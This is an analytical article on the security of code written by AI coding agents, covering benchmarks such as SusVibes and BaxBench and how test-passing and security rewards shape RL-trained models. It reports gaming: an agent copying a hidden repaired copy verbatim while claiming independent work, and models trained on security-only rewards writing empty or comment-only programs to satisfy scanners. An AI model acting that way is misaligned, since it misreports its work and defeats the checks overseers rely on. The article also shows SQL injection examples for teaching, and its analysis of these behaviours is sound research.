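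Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, attributes the revisions partly to faulty scoring and partly to agents copying existing repairs. The scoring software counted failed tests without always checking which ones had failed, so a solution for the image library Pillow received credit for security even though it failed the one security test that mattered. While working on Mako, a library for generating text from templates, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed, already repaired copy in a hidden folder and reproduced its code character for character. The agent said the copy confirmed a solution it had worked out on its own, but its record contained no earlier draft.

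In 137 of the 182 cases that Endor Labs classified as cheating, the model seemed to remember the repair from training. Solutions repeated long comments from the original developer word for word, or included the official number of a vulnerability that the task had never mentioned. After the review, the secure score of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, while that of GPT-5.4 in Codex rose by 4.5 points.

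Removing recalled solutions makes sense for predicting how an agent will handle a new feature, which has no published repair. But it changes the ranking, and a language model makes the final judgement on each suspicious case. If recalled solutions counted, Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 on security by 46.4% to 41.3% (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). Without them, Fable 5.1 leads by five points. GPT-6 Astra's score is unaffected, because a review of 16 suspicious solutions confirmed none as cheating (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*).

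Each agent attempts each task only once, so small differences between entries mean little. Endor Labs also repeated the SusVibes experiment with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4. In its run, 55.3% of solutions worked and 7.8% were both working and secure, compared with 57.0% and 11.8% in the ICML version of the SusVibes paper, which uses the revised set of tasks. The wide gap between working and secure code appears in both results, so it doesn't depend on Endor Labs' choices.

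### Evidence from C and C++ and from a second vendor

SusVibes covers only Python. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 105 tasks in C and C++, where memory errors are a common source of vulnerabilities. The tasks come from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs in open-source software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. Each task recreates the point where a developer introduced a vulnerability, and the agent has to make the change instead. The benchmark runs functional tests and checks for vulnerabilities by both scanning and running the code. The evaluation covered five agents and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result was correct and secure code on 25 tasks (23.8%).

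*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. Kabanov gave four models from that spring (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) 200 tasks from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, which uses short snippets. The models produced correct code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers were both correct and free of the flaw that the task targeted. Checkmarx, another security vendor, paid for the study but said it had no part in designing the tests or drawing the conclusions.

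These security scores are higher than the League's scores for the same models, which ranged from 14.5% to 24.0% in June. Differences in the mix of tasks or the League's removal of recalled solutions may explain the gap. In both sources, functional scores were several times higher than security scores.

Kabanov also found that models could often name the right defence when asked. In several cases, a model described the exact protection in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. Telling the models to follow good security practice raised the share of working, secure solutions on repository tasks by only 1 to 8 points. Requiring an analysis of possible attacks before any code raised it to 43–49%, and a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The extra steps took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

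### What the surrounding code contributes

In a repository, whether a feature is secure may depend on a file that the request doesn't mention. One League task concerned Home Assistant, a home automation program that lets users read an error log at a web address. The original developer had served the log as a static file, which the web server sends out directly without checking that the user is logged in. The feature worked, but anyone on the network could read the log, which might contain private data.

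Fable 5.1 was the only model in the League to solve this task securely. According to Compagna's account of the run, the agent spent its first 38 turns reading, including the code that handles logins and the code that serves static files. It learned from the static file code that static files bypass the login check, then wrote a version that requires a login. A logged-in user sees the same log whether or not the login is required, so both the secure and insecure versions would pass a functional test that logs in first.

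Insecure existing code can also lead agents to write insecure code. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents similar tasks in repositories with secure and insecure code. Across 96 tasks that involved adding a web application next to others, insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4% on average. In 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks involving memory safety, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. When asked to explain their choices, agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code, and they recognized the vulnerability in 69.9%.

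SusVibes tasks start from versions of projects that had a known vulnerability. The pipeline deletes the flawed feature, but similar mistakes may remain elsewhere, so agents could have produced some of the insecure solutions by imitating the project's existing code. Such solutions would also pass the functional tests, since the original developers' code passed them.

### Tasks chosen because people failed them

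Every SusVibes task is based on a feature that a human developer first wrote insecurely, so a rate of 79% on these tasks doesn't mean that 79% of an agent's everyday code is vulnerable.

Suppose developers write 10,000 features. Security hardly matters in 9,000 of them, and one in 1,000 of these is insecure. The other 1,000 are features like login code, and half of them are insecure. That makes 9 + 500 = 509 insecure features, about 5% of the total. Other, equally skilled developers then write those 509 features again as a benchmark. About 250 of the new versions, or 49%, will be insecure. The rate of insecure code is therefore almost ten times higher on the benchmark than in everyday work, despite equal skill.

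The original developers can't serve as a comparison either, because the pipeline keeps only tasks where their versions fail the security tests. An agent that scores 11.8% therefore does better than they did, but so would almost any group of programmers who tried the same tasks afresh. A fair comparison would need new developers to attempt the features under the same conditions as the agents. SecureVibeBench has the same limitation, since it also starts from changes in which a person introduced a vulnerability.

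The security tests bias the results in the opposite direction, because they check for the flaw that the original developer made and would miss any different mistake an agent makes while writing 175 new lines. So the benchmark overstates how often agents make the known mistake in ordinary work, but may understate how many mistakes they make on these features.

Task selection distorts comparisons between agents less, because they all face the same tasks. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, and the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, are evidence about security-sensitive features even if the rate in everyday work is different.

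### An audit of ordinary bug fixes

Each SWE-bench task includes the patch a developer wrote, so patches from models and agents can be compared with human ones. The tasks were not chosen for their relevance to security. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used SWE-bench to compare developers with two models and four agents. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote patches for about 21,000 issues, including those in a large training set that SWE-bench supplies alongside its 2,294 test tasks. The researchers gave it the files the developer had edited and asked it to rewrite them in full. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote patches only for the test tasks.

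To find vulnerabilities, the researchers ran three scanners (CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit) on the files before and after each patch and counted only new warnings. They kept a file if at least two scanners found something new in it, and one researcher then inspected each remaining warning by hand. Llama's patches had 135 confirmed vulnerabilities across 131 issues, compared with 12 in the developers' patches for the same issues.

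One issue asked for stronger password protection. The project already used Argon2, a hash designed to be slow to compute. Instead of upgrading it, Llama wrote a new version based on SHA-256, a fast hash that makes passwords easier to guess, and added a check that used MD5, which is weaker still. Other flaws included passing unchecked text to the operating system as a command (79 times) and running a user's text as Python code (39 times in Llama's patches and once in the developers').

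The filtering may exaggerate the elevenfold difference in vulnerabilities between Llama and the developers. The scanners raised similar numbers of new warnings for each, 1,440 for Llama and 1,398 for the developers, but requiring two scanners to agree removed almost all the warnings about the developers. When the researchers examined 60 warnings that only one scanner had raised, they found six genuine insecure patterns, four of them in developers' patches. That sample is too small to estimate a rate. But if, for illustration, one in 20 of the discarded warnings on each side were genuine, the totals would be about 198 for Llama and 81 for the developers, a ratio of about two and a half to one.

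The comparison also sets Llama's unreviewed first drafts against developers' patches that had been accepted into their projects, which usually means someone else had looked at them. Llama also could not run its code or look at other files.

On the test tasks, the numbers are small for everything except one agent:

| Source of the patches | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|
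| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9 | 8 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 44 | 11 |

The gap between three vulnerabilities and two is too small to be evidence of a difference between GPT-5.4 nano and the developers. Most of OpenHands' 44 vulnerabilities came from three issues, and its patch for one of them ran to more than 500,000 lines. In another case, Django was producing a faulty database query, and the developer removed the faulty part in a couple of lines. OpenHands bypassed Django's query-building tools and assembled a query from pieces of text, which made it possible for an attacker to insert database commands. Across the models and agents, flawed patches tended to edit more files than other patches.

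Sajadi and colleagues don't report whether the flawed patches passed SWE-bench's tests. They argue that functional tests alone are unlikely to catch such flaws, which is plausible for the password example. But the four agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues, so many of the flawed patches may have failed for other reasons. A test-passing reward would discourage those patches and reinforce only the unknown number of flawed ones that passed.

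## Is the reward the cause?

Rewarding a model only for passing tests can make its code less secure. Researchers saw this when they compared small models before and after such training. No published study appears to make the same comparison for a leading commercial model, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of the security gap in those models comes from the reward.

A gap that persists while rewards ignore security fits the critics' argument, but also other explanations. Models may have learned insecure habits from public code, users may not have asked for security, or models may fail to recognize flaws in the code they write. Comparing successive releases can't separate these causes, because companies change many things at once. For example, *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found that Llama 3 models wrote vulnerable code more often than the older CodeLlama, which Meta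 had built on Llama 2. But CodeLlama also specializes in programming, and the paper notes that training data and instruction tuning differ between generations. Among the eight models tested, those specialized for code were generally safer, but Qwen 3 Coder was the least secure of the Qwen flagships.

### Habits from public code

If models learn mistakes from public code, the most common mistakes should appear in every model, regardless of who trained it. Nearly every model writes code that is vulnerable to log injection, which fits this prediction, and Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that the weakness goes beyond any single company's methods.

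The companies may share more than their training data, which weakens this evidence. If they all use test-passing rewards, and the tests all use one-line log messages, the reward would leave the same mistake uncorrected in all their models. Separating the two explanations requires changing the training examples while holding the model fixed.

In a small-scale experiment reported in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on secure solutions to database tasks, then gave it new tasks of the same kind. The share of its programs that passed a security scan rose from 46% to 92%, and the share that worked rose from 60% to 75%. On a broader benchmark with 17 types of weakness, the same method raised the share that passed the scan only from 34% to 51%. Examples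 shape a model's habits, but more strongly when they closely match the task.

### What the user asked for

Functional tests check what the user requested, and most requests don't mention security. If that fully explained the security gap, asking for secure code should close it.

The agents in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* already had a general reminder to follow good security practice. The paper also tested two stronger hints, using SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In one, the agent chose the likely weaknesses from a list of CWE types before writing any code. In the other, the prompt named the exact weakness that the security tests would check.

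| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Prompt names the exact weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Even when told which weakness to avoid, the agent introduced it in most of its working solutions. Naming the weakness led to 28 secure solutions instead of 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Both hints also reduced the number of working solutions, and the researchers suspect that the agent focused on security and neglected functional requirements or unusual cases.

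When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, it chose about seven types per task, although most tasks had only one relevant type. Its choices included the relevant type for 67% of the secure solutions and 56% of those that worked but were insecure, so the agent often named the weakness and still failed to prevent it. It may have failed to find the line of code where the weakness applied, which is harder than naming a category.

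Security reminders helped more in the original *BaxBench* paper (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on complete web backends. The paper compared prompts with no reminder, a general reminder, and a list of every vulnerability the attacks would target. The general reminder considerably improved the results of the three models that reasoned before answering (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-R1) but made no significant difference to the others. The full list gave every model its best score for working, secure code, although it generally reduced the number of applications that worked. Developers could rarely write such a list, because they would have to foresee every attack.

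The effect also depended on the application. For a logging service and a message board, a reminder changed the models' solutions from mostly insecure to almost all secure. In these cases the models could write secure code but didn't do so unprompted.

Other results are less encouraging. *Broken by Default* (2026) told five models to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that stores it. Across 50 prompts, the average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. GPT-4o improved by eight percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change, and Llama 3.3 got two points worse, a difference of one program. Mistakes in allocating memory barely changed in any model. The paper suggests that instructions don't override memory-handling patterns learned from training data.

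Missing security instructions therefore explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues greatly improved the results of three of four recent models by adding one sentence to the tasks, and an added instruction was enough for some of BaxBench's applications. But most of the working code in SusVibes stayed insecure under every prompt, so a missing instruction can't be the main cause there.

### Can models recognize insecure code?

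Asking a model to avoid a flaw will help little if the model can't recognize it. To examine whether models recognize flaws in their own code, Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 security-critical Python tasks. In a separate request, each model estimated the probability that its program was secure and the probability that it worked. The researchers compared these estimates with the results of functional tests and attacks.

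A model is well calibrated if, among the programs it rates 80% likely to be secure, about 80% are. All three models tended to be overconfident, but they judged whether programs were secure more reliably than whether they worked, so the problem isn't limited to security. Part of the overconfidence about security may come from the method. The prompt told the model to assume that its program passed the functional tests, but the researchers then counted every program that failed those tests as insecure, so even an accurate estimate would look too high.

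The researchers also tried using the models' confidence to decide which programs needed repair. This removed few vulnerabilities and often broke code that had worked. Models rarely made repairs that required replacing an insecure function with a secure one, such as replacing `pickle`, a Python storage format that can run hidden commands when a program loads a file, with `json`. Calibration was also worse in repositories than in self-contained tasks.

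These models are fairly old and small, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, GPT-5.2 read programs written for CWEval and judged whether each was secure. It was right 61% of the time, not much better than guessing, and it wrongly judged half of the secure ones insecure. When it instead read a record of what happened during an attack, it was right 88% of the time.

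In the same paper, GPT-5.4 mini repaired its own programs for up to five rounds. When its feedback came from successful attacks, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 61% to 87%. When the feedback came from a language model that had only read the source code, that share didn't rise, even though the reviewing model's approval rate rose by 16 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini could therefore fix many of the flaws once it was shown a successful attack, but it couldn't reliably find them from the code alone.

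This explanation is compatible with the one about rewards. A test-passing reward gives a model no practice at noticing flaws, so it could be one reason that ability is weak.

### Languages, libraries and nearby code

The security of a model's code can depend on the programming language. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the widest difference between languages in programs that check digital signatures (CWE-347). For example, a website may give a user a signed token as proof of identity and check the signature when the token comes back. A secure program also accepts only a signing algorithm chosen in advance.

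Averaged over all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs failed the security test, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The insecure Go and C programs checked the signature with the right key but accepted any algorithm from the same family. The Python library refuses to read a token unless the programmer names an algorithm, so nearly every Python program does:

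```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

Each model had the same training whichever language it was writing, so the reward can't be the only thing that determines security. But the finding also supports part of the critics' argument. In Python, a program that leaves out the algorithm crashes and fails its functional tests, so a test-passing reward would teach a model to include it, whereas in Go a program with the same omission passes. The Python library's designers turned a security requirement into a functional one, which is the simplest case of spillover.

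The difference between languages is even larger for programs that read YAML, a text format often used for settings. Of the working programs, 80% of those in Python were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript. The Python prompt in CWEval imports a loader that can run commands hidden in the file, and most programs used it. About one in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and those were always secure. The JavaScript loader is safe by default. Part of the measured gap on this weakness therefore comes from what the prompt contains.

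Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. For example, safely displaying a visitor's name on a web page takes a single call in Python or Go, but in C the programmer must write a function to neutralize any commands in the name. All of Gemini 3.7 Flash's working C programs were insecure on this point, and almost none of its Python or Go programs were. Vero and colleagues also found that secure BaxBench solutions were longer than insecure ones, by 5.9% on average and by 15.1% for a calculator, where the easy answer is to run the visitor's text as a program.

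Existing code in a repository can make new code more secure as well as less secure. When Vechev told agents to follow the style of neighbouring web applications, secure neighbours made the new code more secure. The influence of both secure and insecure neighbours grew as their number rose from one to five. The gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 7.8% in these tasks, far smaller than in the C and C++ repositories, where the new code had to call the existing code to work.

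Wu and colleagues found a related pattern when they gave agents tasks of three sizes, from a single function to a whole module. Every model produced fewer working solutions as tasks got larger, but the share of all tasks with working, secure code stayed level or rose. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working, secure code for nearly a third of the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent building a whole module chooses its own checks, while the code around a small gap can lead it to reproduce the vulnerable original. If so, benchmarks that delete one flawed feature and have agents replace it may understate the security of code that agents write from scratch.

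### Comparing one release with the next

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro and concludes that current training aimed at reasoning improves function much more than security. Gemini 3 Pro was the more secure model only with the SWE-agent harness. There it solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro (69 instead of 34), but the secure share of its solutions to the shared tasks was only 1.3 times as high.

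That rise probably amounts to one to three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's secure share was 36.4%, and since the older model solved only 34 tasks in all, that share must be 4 of 11 shared tasks, 8 of 22 or 12 of 33. Even a larger sample would not show that the reward was responsible, because Google hasn't said how its training changed between the two models.

Results for more recent models are steadier. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* ran four of them on SusVibes and averaged the results over three harnesses. The insecure shares are calculated from the paper's scores.

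| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1% | 12.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |

The best model solved almost twice as many tasks as the worst, yet the insecure share of working code stayed between 70% and 75%. This is what the neutral case predicts, though the comparison is only between models that differ in many ways.

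Any explanation has to account for the model families that have done better. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what narrowed its models' gap on CWEval so sharply. One possible reason is that GPT-4o answered immediately while its successors reasoned first. But reasoning can't be the only way to improve, because DeepSeek V3.2 had a smaller gap at 50 attempts than V3, though the two are the same size and neither reasoned before answering in these tests. A change in training must explain this, unless V3.2 had seen the benchmark, which became public after V3 came out. The gap is therefore not an inevitable result of making models better at programming.

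### The same model before and after

Yao and colleagues ran a more direct test as a side experiment in their study of rewards that include security. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters using Proximal Policy Optimization, the RL method from which GRPO derives. In one version of the training, the reward was the share of functional tests that a program passed, with a penalty for code that wouldn't run. They then compared the trained models with the original models on new tasks.

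They used two security benchmarks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks, and covers 17 types of weakness. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all of which involve building a database query from a user's input. The following two lines show the choice that such a task presents:

```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT number FROM rooms WHERE type = '{kind}'")
cur.execute("SELECT number FROM rooms WHERE type = ?", (kind,))
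```

Both lines find the double rooms if the user types `double`. But if the user types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first line selects rooms whose type is `x` or for which 1 equals 1, so the database returns every room. This is SQL injection. The second line sends the input separately from the query, so the database treats it only as a room type and finds nothing.

Yao and colleagues judged security with their own static analysis scanner. The table shows the share of tasks with working code and the share of that working code that the scanner flagged. The second share is calculated from their scores.

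| Benchmark and model size | Working, before | Working, after | Flagged, before | Flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5 billion | 13% | 73% | 71% | 88% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3 billion | 28% | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7 billion | 30% | 78% | 63% | 63% |
| SafeSQL, 0.5 billion | 41% | 78% | 51% | 97% |
| SafeSQL, 3 billion | 60% | 86% | 55% | 93% |
| SafeSQL, 7 billion | 65% | 87% | 9% | 96% |

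On SecCodePLT+, the largest model's results matched the neutral case. It solved 49 tasks before training and 128 after, and 63% of its working code was insecure both times. The insecure share rose for the two smaller models, but they solved so many more tasks after training that a change in the mix of tasks could explain the increase.

A change in which tasks the model solves can't explain the result on SafeSQL. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote working code that passed the scanner for 50 of the 85 tasks before training and for three afterwards. Only 11 tasks had no working solution after training, so on at least 36 tasks the model must have gone from working code that the scanner accepted to working code that it flagged, which is the conflict case.

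The reason for this is less clear. RL tends to reinforce whichever correct solution is already most common, which would have helped security here, since 50 of the model's 55 working solutions were secure before training. Secure programs also had no obvious disadvantage at that point. Of the 75 programs that passed the scanner, 67% worked, compared with five of the ten that it flagged.

One possible cause is that Python's `input` function returns text, even if the user types a number. If a program pastes `100` into a query that looks for an average price above 100, the database reads it as a number and the query works. If the program instead sends the text `100` separately, as the secure version does, SQLite won't convert it to a number when comparing it with an average, and the query finds nothing. The secure version must therefore convert the text first, and a model that hadn't learned to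 do this would get more reward for pasting. Yao and colleagues show a model trained on both function and security learning to make this conversion, but they don't examine what drove the change under the test-passing reward.

They also measured maintainability, a quality unrelated to attacks, on a third benchmark, APPS+. A scanner checked, for example, whether programs stated what type of data each function accepts. Among the working programs of the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% met this standard both before and after training on tests. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figure was 20% both times. Here, a quality that training did not reward stayed the same while the number of working programs rose.

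*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) also points towards neglect. A model trained without the security term in its reward ended up with a safety score close to its score before training, though the functional reward measured similarity to the model's earlier code and didn't use tests.

The SafeSQL result shows that a test-passing reward can cause insecurity, but it's a poor guide to how often this happens in commercial training. The models were tiny by current standards. Every SafeSQL training task offered the same choice between a secure and an insecure query, whereas a company's training tasks vary widely and many involve nothing an attacker could exploit. The scanner also tends to over-flag code, so it may have flagged some queries that weren't exploitable. These false positives could inflate the 96% figure, but to explain the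 result they would also have to account for the rise from 9%.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive test would compare three copies of one recent model. The first would be trained with a test-passing reward on an ordinary mix of programming tasks. The second would get the same tasks with a security score added to the reward, to confirm that this training can affect code security at all. The third would get no further training. All three would share the same pretraining, so public code couldn't explain any difference between them.

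The researchers would then have each copy write many programs for the same new tasks and attack the programs that work. To distinguish neglect, conflict and spillover, they would compare the copies, task by task, on the share of working programs that are insecure. If a copy writes 100 programs per task, half of them work, and 40% of the working ones are insecure, the estimate for a single task has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The standard error of the average over 119 tasks, the number in CWEval, is below one point. Random differences between training runs would probably matter more, so the researchers should repeat each training run several times. Testing each copy with and without a security reminder would also show whether training had removed the ability to write secure code or only the tendency to do so without a reminder.

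The companies could do much of this already, because they can keep copies of their models from before and after RL. Outsiders can compare at least one suitable pair, DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because DeepSeek has released the weights of both. It trained R1-Zero from V3-Base with RL alone. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for mathematics and logic, so the comparison would not completely isolate the effect of test-based rewards, but it would rule out changes in pretraining data and model size as causes.

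## What happens when a security score is added to the reward?

Adding a security score to the reward makes small models write more secure code, often with little loss of function. How much of the gain is real depends on how the reward combines the security and function scores and on what produces the security score. Researchers have mostly used scanners or other language models, and a model can learn to get high scores from either without writing safer code. Most of the experiments used models with seven billion parameters or fewer, so they are better evidence about the method than about commercial models.

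### Teaching by example

Before researchers rewarded models for security, they trained them on examples of secure and insecure code. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which learns from about 1,600 programs taken from GitHub commits that repaired vulnerabilities. Each repair supplies an insecure and a secure version of the same code. SVEN keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a prefix, a short sequence of extra numerical inputs that steers the model towards secure code. Training pushes the prefix to favour the secure version on the lines that the repair changed, and penalizes departures from the original model's predictions on the other lines to preserve the model's ability to write working code.

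With this prefix, a 2.7-billion-parameter model wrote secure programs 92.3% of the time, up from 59.1%, and its HumanEval score hardly changed. Two methods from 2024 changed the model itself. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on secure and insecure code mixed with ordinary programming examples. ProSec generates its own examples and trains the model to prefer a repaired program to the vulnerable original.

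HumanEval is a poor check on the side effects of security training because a general benchmark can hide a loss of function on security-sensitive tasks. Peng and colleagues found on CWEval that SafeCoder halved the share of CodeLlama's programs that worked. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* reports a retest in which the tuned CodeLlama solved 34.9% of the problems on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, compared with 26.0% for the original. On security-sensitive tasks, its function score fell from 39.4% to 30.9%.

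*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't retrain the model: CodeGuard+, which steers the model's choice of words, and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt. It used each method to generate code for more than 2,000 Python tasks and checked the same programs for both function and security. One task asked for a function that creates several text files, writes a random digit into each and resets the cursor. The original model's version worked but didn't check the folder name. With CodeGuard+, the model deleted everything that touched a file, leaving code that had no vulnerability but did nothing useful.

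Dai and colleagues read 183 programs by one model that had worked before a method was applied but no longer worked afterwards, even though scanners called them secure. In 143 of them (78%), the method had removed the code related to the vulnerability. A few others were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated many times.

### Adding the scores or requiring both

Reinforcement learning can score function and security on every program, but the result depends on how the reward combines them. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a weighted sum:

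```
reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security
```

The security score comes from Bandit, a scanner for Python. The function score gives partial credit, because small models fail almost every test and learn nothing from a reward that is always zero. A program gets 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

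Under this formula, a program that prints one wrong word gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. A program that passes every test but has a security score of 0 gets only 0.60. A harmless but useless program therefore gets a higher reward than a useful but insecure one.

The pilot evaluation can't show whether the security term works. It used 20 programming-contest problems, in which a program reads some text and prints an answer, so there was little to attack. Bandit found nothing in any program, so every security score was 1. Three of the four models had an average reward of 0.40, which is the security term's contribution alone. If the scanner also found nothing during training, the term would have no effect. GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's average reward, which would cancel the term.

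The alternative is a conjunctive reward, which gives 1 to a program that works and is secure and 0 to all others. It can be compared with the weighted sum using the formula for the optimum of RL with a drift penalty, from the earlier discussion of why test-passing rewards neglect security. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs work and are secure, 20% work but are insecure, 40% are secure but broken, and 10% are neither. The table uses the same penalty as before, so a reward of 1 multiplies a program's weight by 19. The weighted sum counts function and security equally.

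| Reward | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Broken but secure | Neither | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Function only | 57% | 38% | 4% | 1% | 40% |
| Security only | 42% | 1% | 56% | 1% | 3% |
| Weighted sum | 68% | 10% | 21% | 1% | 13% |
| Conjunctive | 89% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The conjunctive reward does best because it gives nothing for code that works but isn't secure, or is secure but doesn't work. A weighted sum gives 0.5 for secure code that doesn't work, and on a hard task that can be more than a model earns by trying to solve it. If a model's real attempts work 20% of the time and are secure 40% of the time, they earn 0.3 on average, while a function with an empty body reliably earns 0.5.

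The calculation assumes that the model already writes some programs of every kind, and the conjunctive reward can fail when it doesn't. If only one program in 100 is both working and secure, about 85% of GRPO's groups of 16 will contain no such program. Every program in those groups gets 0, so the model learns nothing from them. A weighted sum still gives credit for working code that isn't secure, so a weak model can learn from it.

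A product of graded scores is a compromise, and Dai and colleagues propose one for evaluation, though not as a reward. An insecure program gets 0, and a secure one gets (e^p − 1)/(e − 1), where p is the share of tests it passes. A secure program therefore gets 0.38 for passing half of the tests and 1 for passing all of them. Empty code that passes no tests gets 0.

### REAL: tests plus a scanner

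The experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which a test-passing reward made database queries much less secure, was mainly a study of a combined reward called REAL. REAL averages the share of functional tests the code passes and a security score, which is 1 if a scanner finds no flaws and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets a reward of −1. The scanner checks for 18 types of weakness, mostly by tracing how data moves through the program. For SQL injection, it checks whether text typed by a user can reach the database without passing through a safeguard.

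Yao and colleagues first rewarded security alone. The model learned to write empty programs or only comments, in which a scanner has nothing to find. They then trained models with each score separately and with both together. The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Passes scanner | Both | SafeSQL: works | Passes scanner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
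| Before training | 30% | 39% | 11% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Scanner only | 34% | 84% | 29% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and scanner | 76% | 83% | 62% | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training with the combined reward lowered the function score by only one or two points compared with training on tests alone, and it more than doubled the share of programs that passed both checks. So a model can learn both skills on these tasks, and the trade-off that Dai and colleagues found isn't inevitable. REAL also beat fine-tuning on secure example solutions, which reached 46% on SecCodePLT+ and 73% on SafeSQL with the same model. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, fine-tuning on the examples did slightly better than REAL on SecCodePLT+.

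The security figures come from the scanner that supplied the reward, so the table shows that the models learned to pass that scanner but is much weaker evidence that their code resists attack. Another comparison in the paper has the same problem. When Yao and colleagues replaced the scanner in the reward with ready-made security tests, only 32% of the programs on SecCodePLT+ passed both checks. But the scanner graded those programs too, which favours the models trained on it.

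### SecCoderX: a reward without tests

REAL can train only on tasks that have functional tests. SecCoderX, the system in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, uses neither tests nor scanners. The researchers considered scanners too slow to score thousands of programs at every training step, and many scanners work only on complete programs that compile.

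The researchers first needed programming tasks likely to elicit insecure code. Public datasets contain many vulnerable snippets from real projects, but not the requests that led to them. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each snippet and describe five or ten projects in which similar code might occur. For each project, a language model wrote a programming task likely to elicit the same weakness without hinting at it, in one of five languages chosen at random. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types.

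One snippet came from a C server program and had a link-following weakness (CWE-59), in which a program follows a symbolic link to a file it shouldn't touch. It led to a task about software that builds and tests programs automatically, which involves writing a Python function that creates a folder inside a workspace and puts a log file in it. The function must reject paths containing `../`, much like the repair to `read_from_folder`, but the task doesn't mention symbolic links.

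The second component is a judge, an eight-billion-parameter language model that classifies programs as vulnerable or not. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 37,000 labelled snippets, each with written reasoning from GPT-4.1, and then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts. In training, the judge also receives the CWE type that the task was written to provoke. Checking for a named weakness is easier than searching for any weakness, and providing the CWE type raised the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.0% to 67.9% on four test sets. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%.

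The third component is the reward itself:

```
reward = format + vulnerability + length
         + vulnerability × length × (1 + similarity)
```

- Format is 1 if the answer encloses its code in the usual markers, and 0 otherwise.
- Vulnerability is 2 if the judge considers the program secure, and 0 otherwise.
- Length compares the number of lines with the answer the model gave to the same task before training. It is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
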